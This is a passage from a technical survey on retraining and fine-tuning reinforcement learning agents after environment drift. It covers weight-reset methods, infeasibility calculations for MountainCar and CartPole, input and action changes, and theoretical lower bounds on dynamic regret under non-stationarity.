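where θ_init is a fresh set of random weights and λ and γ are numbers between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 and γ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, while setting λ to 0 and γ to 1 gives retraining from scratch. The procedure has three steps: multiply every weight by λ, add the scaled random weights, and train on the available data.

Shrinking the weights reduces a network's confidence more than it changes its choices. In a three-layer network without constant terms, a λ of 0.6 multiplies the outputs by 0.6³ = 0.216. A policy that pushed left with 73% probability would still prefer left, but with 55% probability, so the agent would explore more in a drifted environment. DQN would also keep the same preferred action, but its value estimates would be far too small until training restored them.

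Nikishin and colleagues instead reset whole layers at regular intervals, replacing their weights with new random ones. The agent keeps its replay memory and continues training on that stored experience. The number of layers reset depends on the task. For SAC, they reset the entire network every 200,000 steps. For SPR, an agent that learned Atari games from the screen, they reset only the last of five layers every 20,000 steps, because the earlier layers had learned to recognise useful image features.

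Sokar and colleagues reset only dormant neurons, in a method called ReDo:

1. At regular intervals, calculate the score of every neuron.
2. Select the neurons whose score is at or below the threshold, usually 0.1.
3. Draw new random incoming weights for them and set their outgoing weights to zero.
4. Continue training as before.

The zero outgoing weights keep the new neurons from changing the network's outputs. The neurons can still learn because their incoming weights are not zero.

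The choice of which neurons to reset matters. Performance collapsed both when Sokar and colleagues reset the same number of neurons at random and when they reset the most active ones. This supports resetting the least active neurons, as Dr. DRL does. But Dr. DRL resets a fixed share of each layer, so it may also reset neurons that are far from dormant.

Continual backpropagation replaces neurons gradually throughout training. Dohare and colleagues rank neurons by a measure of usefulness, u, which they update at every step:

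u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w_out|

Here h is the neuron's activation and the sum covers the sizes of its outgoing weights. A neuron with an activation of 2 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.01 contributes 0.02, while one with an activation of 0.1 and outgoing weights that add up to 5 contributes 0.5. The dormancy score ignores outgoing weights, so it would rate the first neuron as more active even though the second has more influence on the next layer. But in Sokar and colleagues' tests, ReDo did no better with this measure than with the dormancy score, and sometimes did worse.

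At each update, the algorithm adds a fraction of the layer's size to a running count and replaces the least useful neuron when the count passes one. With a fraction of 0.00001 and a layer of 512 neurons, it replaces about one neuron every 200 updates. The new neuron gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Because its outgoing weights are zero, it would immediately rank as useless, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates.

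### Comparison with full retraining

Ash and Adams compared shrink and perturb with retraining by giving a network 1,000 new images at a time and training it each time on all the images so far. With a λ of 0.6 and a little noise, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch at every step, and it trained much faster. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than retraining and still saved time. When they moved a network to a different dataset, shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of fine-tuning and retraining.

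Dohare and colleagues made a similar comparison with a network that learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they also trained a fresh network on the same images for the same number of passes. The continuing network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds and ended with 5% lower accuracy, although it had trained for 20 times as long in total. Shrink and perturb reduced this drop in accuracy, and continual backpropagation eliminated it.

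The early advantage seems to contradict Ash and Adams, who found that a warm start did harm almost immediately. Different training settings may explain this. Dohare and colleagues raised the learning rate again at every stage, varied the images at random and penalised large weights. Ash and Adams used neither a learning-rate schedule nor varied images, and their main comparison used a low learning rate. They also found that other settings could bring warm-started networks level with fresh ones. Whether old weights help or hurt therefore depends partly on how the operator resumes training.

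For SAC, Nikishin and colleagues' reset amounts to retraining from scratch, except that the agent keeps its replay memory. The table gives the average score over the middle half of the results for each of three agents. DrQ learns to control simulated robots from images, and its resets covered the last three of its seven layers.

| Agent | Without resets | With resets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.380 | 0.478 | 26% |
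| SAC | 501 | 656 | 31% |
| DrQ | 569 | 762 | 34% |

Resets helped most when the agents made many updates per time step, which is also when primacy bias is strongest. They brought no major benefit in one running task, where the agent without resets already did well.

When Sokar and colleagues trained DQN on 17 Atari games with frequent updates, ReDo outperformed resetting the last layers and penalizing large weights. Making the network up to four times as wide helped much less than ReDo, and the wider networks had a similar share of dormant neurons to the original. They did not compare ReDo with retraining from scratch in these experiments.

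### The cost in forgotten skill

Resetting layers causes a sudden drop in performance. Nikishin and colleagues' SAC agents usually returned to their previous level within a few thousand steps because they could relearn from the replay memory. Emptying the memory as well did serious harm. PPO has no such memory and would have to collect new experience to relearn whatever a full reset removed.

Keeping the memory after a drift could limit regression but slow the repair. None of these reset studies returned an adapted agent to its original environment to test that trade-off.

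An operator may also be unable to accept a temporary drop in a live system's performance. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the reset agent on stored data before it acts again, or mixing its actions with the old agent's for a while. A copy of the old agent could also stay in service during the repair if its performance is still safe.

Methods that reset only little-used neurons should erase less of what the network has learned. ReDo leaves the network's outputs unchanged if the neurons were completely inactive and changes them only slightly if their activity was low. But a neuron that is inactive now may have been important in an earlier environment. Dohare and colleagues kept the old images in the training set when they added new ones, to study the loss of plasticity separately from forgetting, so their results do not show how much a network trained with continual backpropagation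 would forget without the old data. Grieco and colleagues leave the connection between exploration and forgetting to future work.

### A permanent barrier or slower learning?

Ordinary gradient training can never escape some configurations of weights. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, they produce the same activation and receive the same gradients, so every update changes them in the same way. They stay identical whatever task the network is trained on, and together they can compute no more than one neuron could. Grieco and colleagues cite a more general result by Joudaki and colleagues from 2026, which describes regions that the weights cannot leave under any gradient method, whatever the task.

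Even such a proof does not show that the agent will fail, because the remaining neurons may be enough for the new task. Atari agents, for example, played equally well after Sokar and colleagues removed their dormant neurons. To prove that fine-tuning can never succeed, a researcher would also have to show that the region where the weights are trapped contains no adequate policy.

The experiments cannot provide such proof, and many of their results are consistent with slower learning. In slides titled *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, like the 2023 paper, Sutton, Dohare and colleagues explain that deep learning does "not work" here in the sense that learning slows, eventually to a very low level. If a repair needs a thousand times the operator's budget, slow learning and a permanent barrier lead to the same decision, but a larger budget would help only if the network is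 learning slowly.

The barrier also depends on the training rule. Adding random noise makes identical neurons differ, and resetting σ let the robot arm adapt quickly even though the rest of its network was not replaced. So one fine-tuning method can work on a network where another fails because of the old weights.

Dohare and colleagues go further and argue that lasting plasticity requires a random element in addition to gradient descent. Some of their own results count against this, because networks trained with L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, kept improving over at least 5,000 image tasks. Random resets may therefore be only one way to preserve plasticity.

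The evidence supports both explanations under different conditions. Gradient training can become permanently trapped in one region of possible weights, but the failures observed in practice show only that learning was too slow or had stopped under particular training settings. Long training and many task changes make such failures more likely. Dohare and colleagues note that the loss of learning ability may not occur at all when a network faces only a few tasks.

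This makes gradual loss of plasticity a doubtful explanation for the failures Biagiola and Tonella found. Their agents had trained briefly in one environment and then faced a single change. Overfitting to the original environment and too little exploration are more plausible causes, since both can arise before that change.

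## Which changes defeat retraining from scratch as well?

Retraining from scratch changes only an agent's weights, so it cannot help if the new environment is infeasible, if the observations no longer contain the information the agent needs, or if the network is too small for the new solution. If the inputs or actions have changed, the old design may not run. Most of these failures require redesigning the agent, but an infeasible environment calls for a different machine or a lower requirement. Changes that come faster than any learner can adapt are a separate problem.

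### Infeasible environments: MountainCar

The equations of MountainCar are short enough to prove that some versions of it are infeasible. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a page from the documentation of a public library of test tasks, gives them as

v ← v + u·F − G·cos(3x)

x ← x + v

Here x is the car's position, v is its velocity, and u is −1, 0 or 1 for a push to the left, no push or a push to the right. The engine's force F is 0.001 and gravity G is 0.0025, the defaults that Haj Yahmed and colleagues started from. The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, near the bottom of the valley, and the flag is at 0.5. The simulator limits the car's speed to 0.07, and a wall at −1.2 stops the car completely.

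An energy balance shows how much gravity the car can overcome. A car with velocity v has kinetic energy v²/2, an engine at full power adds F for each unit of distance, and climbing from x to the flag costs (G/3)(sin 1.5 − sin 3x). Since the speed cannot exceed 0.07, the car can reach the flag only if

0.07²/2 + F·(0.5 − x) ≥ (G/3)·(sin 1.5 − sin 3x)

at every position x on the way. With the default engine, this condition is hardest to meet at about x = −0.46. The car has at most 0.00341 units of energy available there, of which 0.00245 come from its speed and 0.00096 from the engine. The table compares this with the energy it needs.

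| Gravity | Energy needed | Energy available | Can the car reach the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 (default) | 0.00165 | 0.00341 | yes |
| 0.004 | 0.00264 | 0.00341 | yes |
| 0.005 | 0.00330 | 0.00341 | barely |
| 0.0055 | 0.00363 | 0.00341 | no |
| 0.02 | 0.0132 | 0.00341 | no |

When gravity exceeds about 0.0052, just over twice the default, no policy can reach the flag, however long an agent trains.

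This calculation is approximate and treats time as continuous, although the simulator moves in steps. Neither Gymnasium nor Biagiola and Tonella publish it. Computing the simulator's equations step by step gives nearly the same limit. At a gravity of 0.005, a car that passes x = −0.39 at top speed and full power slows to a speed of about 0.014 near the top and reaches the flag 27 steps after passing that point. At a gravity of 0.0055, the same car stops at about x = 0.29 and rolls back.

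A weak engine faces a different obstacle. The car uses the left slope for its run-up, but the wall there stands lower than the flag, so the engine has to supply the missing energy over the 1.7 units between them:

1.7·F ≥ (G/3)·(sin 1.5 − sin(−3.6)) = 0.185·G

At the default gravity, this rules out any engine weaker than about 0.00027, roughly a quarter of the default force. Biagiola and Tonella also varied a third parameter, the speed required at the flag. No car can arrive faster than 0.07, so retraining from scratch cannot meet a higher requirement.

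### How much of the MountainCar map is infeasible?

Biagiola and Tonella extend each range to four times the first change that causes a failure. Their search for that change starts by doubling or halving the default, so every range covers at least an eightfold change. The range for gravity must therefore reach at least 0.02, and the range for the engine's force must go down to 0.000125 or lower.

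On a map with exactly these limits, the two energy conditions make about 90% of the area infeasible, and wider ranges would make the share larger. The best of the three agents adapted in 1% of the map. The shape of the hill and the limit on speed may therefore explain most of the failed region, and retraining from scratch would fail there too. The 90% comes from the published rule, so anyone relying on it should first check the actual ranges in AlphaTest's code.

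The remaining 10% is probably too high, because a repaired agent must not only reach the flag but do so within a step limit. The original agents averaged 105 to 109 steps, so a 20% tolerance allows about 126 to 131. At a gravity of 0.005, the car needs three or four half-swings of about 28 steps each to build momentum, then about 45 steps for the final run. The total is roughly 130 to 155 steps, depending on where the car starts, so even a perfect policy would probably exceed the limit. At the default gravity with half the engine force, a similar estimate gives more than 160 steps. The method seems reasonable, since it gives 85 to 120 steps at the default settings, which fits the trained agents' scores.

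Dynamic programming could give an exact answer without any learning, because MountainCar has only two state variables and three actions, and nothing is random after the start. An engineer could divide the state space into a fine grid and work backwards from the flag to find the fewest steps from every state. Repeating this for each cell of the AlphaTest map would show which failures a better agent could avoid.

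If the operator can change the machine, the energy balance helps to choose what to change. The car in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* has an engine force of 0.0015, 50% above the default here. By the same condition, the stronger engine raises the limit on gravity only from about 0.0052 to 0.0059, because most of the energy for the climb comes from the run-up. Raising the top speed by 50% would raise the limit to about 0.009, provided the car had enough time to build up that speed.

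### A less clear case: CartPole

For CartPole, a similar calculation does not prove that heavy carts and poles are infeasible. Suppose a pole at rest leans forward at an angle θ. It stops falling if the cart accelerates forward at 9.8·tan θ, where 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity, and a stronger push brings it back up. Since the push has to accelerate the cart and the pole together, the largest angle it can correct satisfies

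tan θ = force / (9.8 × total mass)

With the standard force of 10 and a total mass of 1.1, this angle is about 43°. The task permits tilts of only up to 15°, so the push is strong enough to correct a resting pole at any permitted angle.

With a cart mass of 10 and a pole mass of 4, the hardest setting in Biagiola and Tonella's invented example, the largest tilt from which the agent can recover falls to about 4°. The agent must react before the pole tilts that far, and even earlier if the pole is already falling. But the standard version starts the pole within 3° of upright, so the agent still has a chance, and a single working controller would prove that the pole can be balanced.

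The formula does not include the pole's length, and the measured CartPole maps kept both masses at their defaults. The formula therefore gives no reason to think that the longest poles on those maps were impossible to balance, although the short track could still have made them so.

### Observations that hide what the agent needs

A missing sensor can make an otherwise feasible environment infeasible for an agent. In MountainCar, for example, a car at the bottom of the valley should usually push in the direction it is already moving to gain momentum. If the velocity sensor fails, the agent receives the same observation there whether the car is moving left or right.

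A simpler example shows how much this can cost. A machine alternates between two states, A and B, and starts in either with equal probability. Pushing left earns one point in A, and pushing right earns one point in B. The observation is the same in both states. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it has to push left with the same probability q at every step. Over 100 steps, the machine spends 50 in each state, and the expected return is

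50·q + 50·(1 − q) = 50.

The return is 50 for every value of q, so 50 is the best any memoryless policy can achieve. If the operator requires 80, retraining from scratch will fail with any budget and any random seed.

Two redesigns would solve this problem. A sensor that distinguishes A from B would allow a return of 100. An agent that remembers its last push and whether it earned a point can work out which state it was in, and therefore which comes next. It guesses only at the first step, so its expected return is 99.5.

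Memory helps here because the states follow a pattern. If the machine picked A or B at random at each step, past states would not help predict the current one, and an agent with memory would also average 50 points. Only a sensor would help. Even if A came up 70% of the time, always pushing left would average 70 points, which would still be too few.

In MountainCar, memory can replace the broken velocity sensor. The simulator's second equation makes the velocity equal to the difference between two successive positions, except when the car hits a wall. An engineer can therefore give the network the last two positions as inputs, or use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

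A missing input does not always matter this much. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* found this for agents that did not know the pole's length. One policy can work for several lengths if they require similar pushes. An engineer with a simulator can test whether the missing input matters by training agents with and without it in the changed environment.

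### Added and removed inputs

A network has a separate set of weights for each input, so a network built for four inputs cannot accept a fifth. Engineers often handle such a change by building a new network and training it from scratch. In *Input Addition and Deletion in Reinforcement*, Bonnici, Gouaïch and Michel (2020) tested whether this is necessary. Their motivating example is a robot that follows its user. It could lose an input when its rear camera breaks, gain one with a new infrared sensor, lose an output when one of its tracks jams, or gain one when an engineer installs another engine.

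Bonnici and colleagues tested only changes to inputs. They used supervised learning, in which the network is trained on correct answers, so the results do not involve rewards or exploration. Each network was recurrent and had to compute an output from one or two streams of numbers. They trained a network for 1,000 iterations, added or removed a stream, and trained it for another 1,000. For comparison, they trained a fresh network on the new set of inputs for 1,000 iterations. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of 81 combinations of settings, varying how much the two streams overlapped, how much each one mattered and how complicated the task was.

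When they added a stream, they kept all the old weights and set the new ones to zero. The enlarged network therefore began with the same outputs as the old one and gradually learned to use the new input. On average, it did better than the fresh network. In one example, where the new stream duplicated the old one, the fresh network's error during training was about four times as large on average.

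Keeping the old weights helped even when the original stream was useless for the task. Bonnici and colleagues suggest that the network had learned something about the structure of the data, or perhaps had only learned to ignore the useless stream. In some cases, adding a new stream with no useful information made performance slightly worse for a few iterations.

The network recovered from losing one of two identical streams and solved the task. But when the lost stream held information that the other lacked, the adapted and fresh networks both failed. In one such run, the adapted network finished with a mean squared error of about 0.03, three times the limit for a solved task, and its average error was only about 9% lower than the fresh network's. More training could not recover information that neither network received, so the remedy would be to repair or replace the sensor.

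These results suggest that an operator who has to change a network's inputs can keep most of its weights. But the advantage shrank as the tasks became more complicated, and 1,000 iterations may be too few to show the losses of plasticity that arise in long training.

Changing a reinforcement learning agent's inputs also affects its replay memory. If a sensor disappears, a program can delete its values from the stored entries. If a sensor is new, the old entries contain no values for it, so the engineer has to discard those entries or fill in estimates, which could mislead the agent.

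### Added and removed actions

Losing an action can make an environment infeasible. Suppose the car in MountainCar can no longer push to the right. It can still climb the left slope, but it can only coast back. Starting from rest at the left wall, it rises at most to the same height on the right, at about x = 0.15. No policy can reach the flag at x = 0.5, so the operator has to repair the engine.

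If the car loses its push to the left instead, it can coast leftwards and use the engine only on the way right. It still gains energy, but only half as often. By a rough count, it would reach the flag in 160 to 200 steps, so it can usually finish within the simulator's limit of 200 steps but would miss the stricter requirement of about 130. The operator could also accept a slower climb in this case.

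A new action needs a new output in the network and enough exploration for the agent to learn what the action does. With DQN, the old replay memory contains no examples of it. If the agent chooses a random action 1% of the time and now has four actions, it tries the new one by chance about once in 400 steps. The agent's first estimate of the action's value is arbitrary, so it may rarely choose the action deliberately. Resuming training with the usual cautious settings could therefore make a useful new action look worthless.

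Some changes to the actions also require a different learning algorithm. In Gymnasium's continuous version of the task, the agent chooses any force between full power left and full power right. The DQN software that Biagiola and Tonella used supports only a fixed set of choices, so an operator would have to divide the range into steps or switch to an algorithm such as PPO or SAC.

### Networks that are too small

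A network can also receive all the information it needs and still be unable to turn it into the right actions. Consider a sorting machine with two sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1. At first, it should push a parcel to the right if at least one sensor reads 1. A network without hidden layers can do this by pushing right whenever

w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + b > 0,

where s₁ and s₂ are the readings, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and b is a constant. The values w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −0.5 give the correct action in all four cases.

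Now suppose the rule changes, and the machine should push right only if exactly one sensor reads 1. The correct action differs in just one of the four cases, but no weights can produce all four correct actions:

1. If both sensors read 0, the machine must not push right, so b ≤ 0.
2. If only one sensor reads 1, it must push right, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0.
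3. If both read 1, it must not push right, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.
4. Subtracting the third condition from the sum in the second gives b > 0, which contradicts the first.

This network can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if all cases are equally common. The limit is the same for fine-tuning and retraining from scratch. Adding a hidden layer with two neurons removes the limit. If s is the sum of the two readings, one neuron can compute max(0, s) and the other max(0, s − 1). Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2, which matches the new rule.

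A recurrent network can also have too little memory. Bonnici and colleagues note that a network with too few internal states fails when the task depends on events too far in the past. For example, a machine that follows a fixed eight-step sequence without a clock needs eight distinguishable internal states, which require at least three on-off memory units.

Proving that a larger network lacks capacity is much harder, because it has many possible combinations of weights. A lack of capacity probably does not explain the CartPole failures. The agents in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* handled many pole lengths with one network, while each of Biagiola and Tonella's agents had to learn only one new setting at a time. But the two studies used different agents, so this comparison cannot rule out a lack of capacity.

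An engineer who has a working controller can test a network's capacity without reinforcement learning by recording the controller's actions in a large set of states and training a fresh network to reproduce them. If the network succeeds, it has enough capacity for that solution, and the original failure must have another cause. If it fails while a larger network succeeds, insufficient capacity is a plausible explanation but not a proven one, because larger networks can also be easier to train.

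An engineer can enlarge a network without discarding its weights by giving the added neurons the same kind of starting weights that ReDo gives to reset neurons. The network's outputs then stay the same until training resumes.

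## How fast can an environment change before no learner keeps up?

An agent that can recover from every drift may still spend most of its time recovering. Suppose a drift arrives every τ seconds and immediately breaks the agent, and each repair takes h seconds. The agent then works properly for at most

1 − h/τ

of the time. In the MountainCar example from Haj Yahmed and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning took 436 seconds and Dr. DRL took 273. With a drift every 500 seconds, the agent would work for about 13% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 45% with Dr. DRL. With a drift every 5,000 seconds, the figures would be 91% and 95%, so faster repair matters most when drifts come almost as quickly as repairs. With a drift every 400 seconds, ordinary fine-tuning would never finish, even though it could repair each drift if it had enough time.

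The formula assumes evenly spaced drifts. If they arrive at random and each new drift restarts the repair, the agent works at a given moment only if no drift occurred in the last h seconds. This has probability e^(−h/τ), which gives 42% and 58% for an average gap of 500 seconds. The agent does better than it would with even spacing because random drifts sometimes come in clusters, and one repair then deals with several.

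Both calculations leave out the time needed to notice a drift, which adds to h. The repair times also come from one agent and one drift in a fast simulator. A repair of 236 episodes can take up to 47,200 steps, which would take a real car up to 79 minutes at ten decisions per second.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

A faster learner would raise these percentages, but some changes are too fast for any learner. Helmbold and Long (1994) point out in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* that if a coin toss decides the correct answer before every prediction, no learner can be right more than half the time. For slower changes, theorists calculate how much reward even the best learner must lose.

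The simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. At each of T steps, the learner picks one of K options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It does not see what the other options would have paid. If μₜ* is the average reward of the best option at step t, and μₜ is the average reward of the option the learner picks, its dynamic regret is the expected value of

Σₜ (μₜ* − μₜ).

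The comparison is demanding because the best option can change at every step, and the learner has to match it each time.

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) uses a variation budget V to limit how much the environment can change. The largest change in any option's average reward at each step, added up over all steps, can be at most V. If two options with average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 swap places, that uses 0.2 of the budget. A budget of 10 therefore allows 50 such swaps, or a slow drift with the same total.

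They prove that every learner has a regret of at least

C·(K·V)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

in some environment within the budget, where C is a positive constant. The result holds for budgets between 1/K and T/K. When rewards never change, good learners have a regret of order √T. Ignoring constants, a million steps then cost about 1,000 units of reward, compared with 10,000 when V is 1.

### Old data mislead and new data are few

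The proof constructs an environment that is hard for every learner. It divides the T steps into batches of length L. In each batch, one option has an average reward of ½ + ε and all the others have ½. At the start of the next batch, a random draw decides which option has the higher average, so earlier observations contain no information about which one it is.

The learner therefore has only L steps to find the good option. Telling an average of ½ from one of ½ + ε takes about 1/ε² observations, because the rewards are noisy. If ε is about 1/√L, the batch ends before the learner can be confident. The rest follows in three steps:

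1. The learner loses about ε on most steps, which adds up to L·ε = √L per batch.
2. There are T/L batches, so the total loss is about T/√L.
3. Each new batch uses ε = 1/√L of the budget, for a total of T/L^(3/2). Setting this equal to V gives L = (T/V)^(2/3) and a total loss of V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

With a million steps and a budget of 10, the batches are about 2,150 steps long and the loss is about 0.02 per step. With a budget of 100,000, a batch lasts fewer than five steps and the loss is about 0.46 per step. These numbers ignore constants, and 0.46 is too high to take literally because ε never exceeds ¼ in the proof. More options also make the problem harder because the learner has to divide its trials among them. In the K-option version in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021), having ten times as many options roughly doubles the regret.

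The loss per step is about (V/T)^(1/3), so it depends on the average rate of change, V/T. If V stays fixed as T grows, the loss per step shrinks towards zero. But if V grows in proportion to T, the loss per step stays the same. The batches then stay the same length, so the learner never gets more time to find the current best option, however many years of old data it has.

An operator who can tolerate a lasting loss of 0.1 per step needs V/T to be at most about 0.001, again ignoring constants. Halving the tolerated loss reduces the allowable rate of change by a factor of eight.

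Besbes and colleagues also show that restarting a standard bandit algorithm at fixed intervals, discarding everything it has learned, comes close to the bound. No method has a better worst-case guarantee, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. Restarting works well because, in the hardest environments, each change makes old data worthless. But a longer pole in CartPole still obeys the same equations, so discarding everything could waste useful knowledge.

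Their simulations only partly match the theory. In an environment with two options whose rewards rose and fell in waves, regret grew as T^0.70 for a fixed budget, close to the predicted exponent of 0.67. When the budget grew in proportion to √T, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. The theory describes very long runs, and the simulations had at most 40,000 steps.

### The cost of checking other options

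Much of this loss comes from noisy rewards, but a learner that observes rewards without noise can also fall behind. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0.4 but may rise to 0.6 at an unknown time. While the learner uses the first option, it cannot see whether the other has improved. Over T steps, checking every m steps loses up to 0.1·T/m in reward, and noticing the improvement late loses up to another 0.1·m. The sum is smallest when m = √T. Over a million steps, that means checking every 1,000 steps and losing up to 200 in total.

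Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the loss from estimating rewards from the loss from monitoring options that may improve unobserved. Low noise reduces the first but does not remove the second. The paper's upper and lower bounds agree within one logarithmic factor for every permitted combination of noise and variation budgets. Zhang also shows that, even in a family of problems without noise, no single policy can match all the policies that know their budgets in advance. The penalty for not knowing them grows at least in proportion to (T/K)^(1/4).

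A repair loop triggered only by a fall in average return would miss such improvements. Missing them is harmless if the operator only needs a fixed level of performance, but it still counts as regret.

### The drift rate a learner can track

A bandit learner sees only the reward of its own choice. Helmbold and Long studied an easier case, where the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction. At each trial, it receives a random input and predicts yes or no. The rule for the correct answer may change between trials. The drift rate Δ is the largest permitted probability that two successive rules give different answers for a random input. To track the rule, the learner must keep its probability of a mistake at or below ε on every trial after an initial period.

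Their algorithm looks only at the most recent examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. It needs about (d/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible rules are. Over that many trials, the true rule can move by Δ times the number of examples. This movement must stay below about ε, so the algorithm can tolerate a drift rate of about

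ε² / (d·ln(1/ε)).

Helmbold and Long also prove a limit for every algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε when learning rules that divide an n-dimensional space with a flat boundary if the drift rate is e⁴·ε²/n or more, where e is about 2.718. The result covers all ε below 1/e², or about 13.5%. With 100 dimensions and a target of 1% mistakes, the limit is a drift rate of about 0.000055, which means the correct answer changes for about one input in 18,000 between examples.

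They explain the proof with water trucks. A truck that is equally likely to be spraying water or empty moves along a dusty road. At regular intervals, the learner has to predict whether a random point on the road is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The first time the point is behind the truck, the learner can only guess. Checking that point reveals whether the truck is spraying.

With n trucks on n roads, the learner has to find this out separately for each truck. Suppose that between one question and the next, the trucks together pass a share Δ of all the points. After √(n/Δ) questions, they have passed a share √(n·Δ) of the points, but the learner has not checked behind about 61% of the trucks. Its chance of a mistake on the next question is therefore about ½ × 0.61 × √(n·Δ). With 100 trucks and Δ = 0.0001, this is about 3%.

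The drift rate is measured per example, so observing more often also helps. Helmbold and Long describe an assembly line whose machines slowly go out of alignment. If the machines drift at a constant speed, halving the error rate requires about four times as many inspections per hour. Similarly, 100 robots that undergo the same drift could pool their data, which would reduce the drift per example by a factor of 100 and the unavoidable error by a factor of about 10.

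The limit applies to two families of yes-or-no rules. Helmbold and Long had no general lower bound for learning functions with numerical outputs, such as the value estimates of a DQN agent.

### Lower bounds for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent has a harder problem than a bandit learner because its actions also determine which states it visits. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define dynamic regret as the difference between the expected return of the best policy for each episode and that of the agent's policy, summed over all episodes. Their variation budget covers changes in both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. They prove that the regret of any algorithm must be at least of order

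(S·A·V)^(1/3)·H^(2/3)·T^(2/3)

in the worst case, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and T the total number of steps. V and T have the same exponents as in the bandit problem. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) obtains these exponents as well for agents that use known features of the states instead of a table. Mao and colleagues also give an algorithm that restarts on a schedule and comes within a factor of about H^(1/3) of their bound.

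In *DARLING* (2026), Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli study environments that stay the same between sudden changes. For N changes in T episodes, they prove a lower bound of order √(S·A·H³·N·T). The largest possible total reward is H·T, so the lost share is about √(S·A·H·N/T). If a change comes every L episodes, N/T is 1/L, and the lost share becomes

√(S·A·H/L).

As in the bandit problem, this share does not shrink over time if changes keep coming at the same rate.

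DARLING runs an ordinary learning algorithm and regularly inserts episodes with random actions. It uses these episodes only to test whether rewards or transitions have changed, and restarts the learner when a test indicates a change. For environments with finitely many states, DARLING matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors, but the proof assumes that changes are far enough apart and that the agent can reach the states where they occur. The guarantee therefore does not cover changes that come too quickly to detect.

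Gerogiannis and colleagues also dispute the proof that Wei and Luo's MASTER algorithm (2021) achieves nearly the best possible regret without advance information about how much the environment will change. They report an error that they do not think anyone can fix. They also calculate that MASTER's alarm could not go off in their tabular experiments before about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes, which would take more than 400 billion years at one episode per second. A guarantee that takes effect only after that long can be useless in practice, even if it is correct.

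*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its result with Wei and Luo's bound. It argues that a large enough transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can achieve near-optimal regret if it learns from enough examples of a good algorithm. The transformer would then perform about as well as the best algorithms, but the lower bounds would still apply to it.

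### Updating a solution after a small change

These bounds concern the data a learner needs to discover what has changed. But even a learner that knows exactly what has changed may need a lot of computation to update its solution. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) analyzes the smallest possible change to an environment, where some probability moves from one possible next state to another for one action in one state. The algorithm then has to update its estimate of the best achievable return.

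Finding the best option again after a small change can be slow. Suppose a delivery company has 20 depots and a million possible routes, each visiting ten depots. A route's value is the share of its depots that are open. When one depot closes, about half a million routes lose value, and any of the others might now be the best. Papadimitriou and Peng show that, under a standard assumption, no method can avoid most of the work in every case, though a clever data structure might avoid checking every route.

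The assumption is the strong exponential time hypothesis. It concerns a class of logical puzzles with n yes-or-no variables, and implies that for the hardest of them, no method is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. If it is true, no algorithm can process a worst-case sequence of small changes with an average time per change substantially below

S·A·H.

The paper's abstract describes this as almost the number of states, but the theorem also includes the number of actions and steps. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, the product is a billion. The limit applies even to very rough estimates, such as deciding whether the best return ever reaches H/4 or always stays below H/100. The limit is an average over the sequence, so some individual updates may still be quick.

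The proof turns a hard problem about sets into a sequence of environments. The problem is to decide, given two large collections of sets, whether any set in the first contains a set in the second. In the delivery example, each route is a set of depots in the first collection, and the open depots form a set in the second. The algorithm goes through the second collection by opening and closing depots. After each round, the value of the best route shows whether any route contains all the open depots. If every update were fast, this procedure would solve the set problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

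In these environments, each action leads to only a few possible next states, so solving the problem again takes only slightly more than S·A·H operations. Updating the old solution therefore takes almost as much computation as recomputing it. Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating. They suggest that a practical method could explore further after each change and restart once this stops helping.

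An added action takes much less time to process. It cannot lower the best achievable return from a state, because the agent can ignore it. The paper's algorithm propagates an increase only when it exceeds ε/(4H), where ε is the permitted error. A return cannot exceed H, so each state's value changes at most 4H²/ε times. The average time per added action is of order H⁵/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of states. This assumes that the algorithm can sample the new action's results at any time, which is possible in a simulator but not for an agent that must first reach the right state.

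### Worst cases and deployed networks

None of these theorems establishes how fast an environment can change before a particular deployed network fails to keep up. The lower bounds show that for every learner there is some environment in which it does badly, and the proofs choose environments with as little structure as possible. Papadimitriou and Peng write that a worst-case result is "never the last word" on a problem's difficulty. Their theorem does not cover neural networks, although they suspect that a similar one does.

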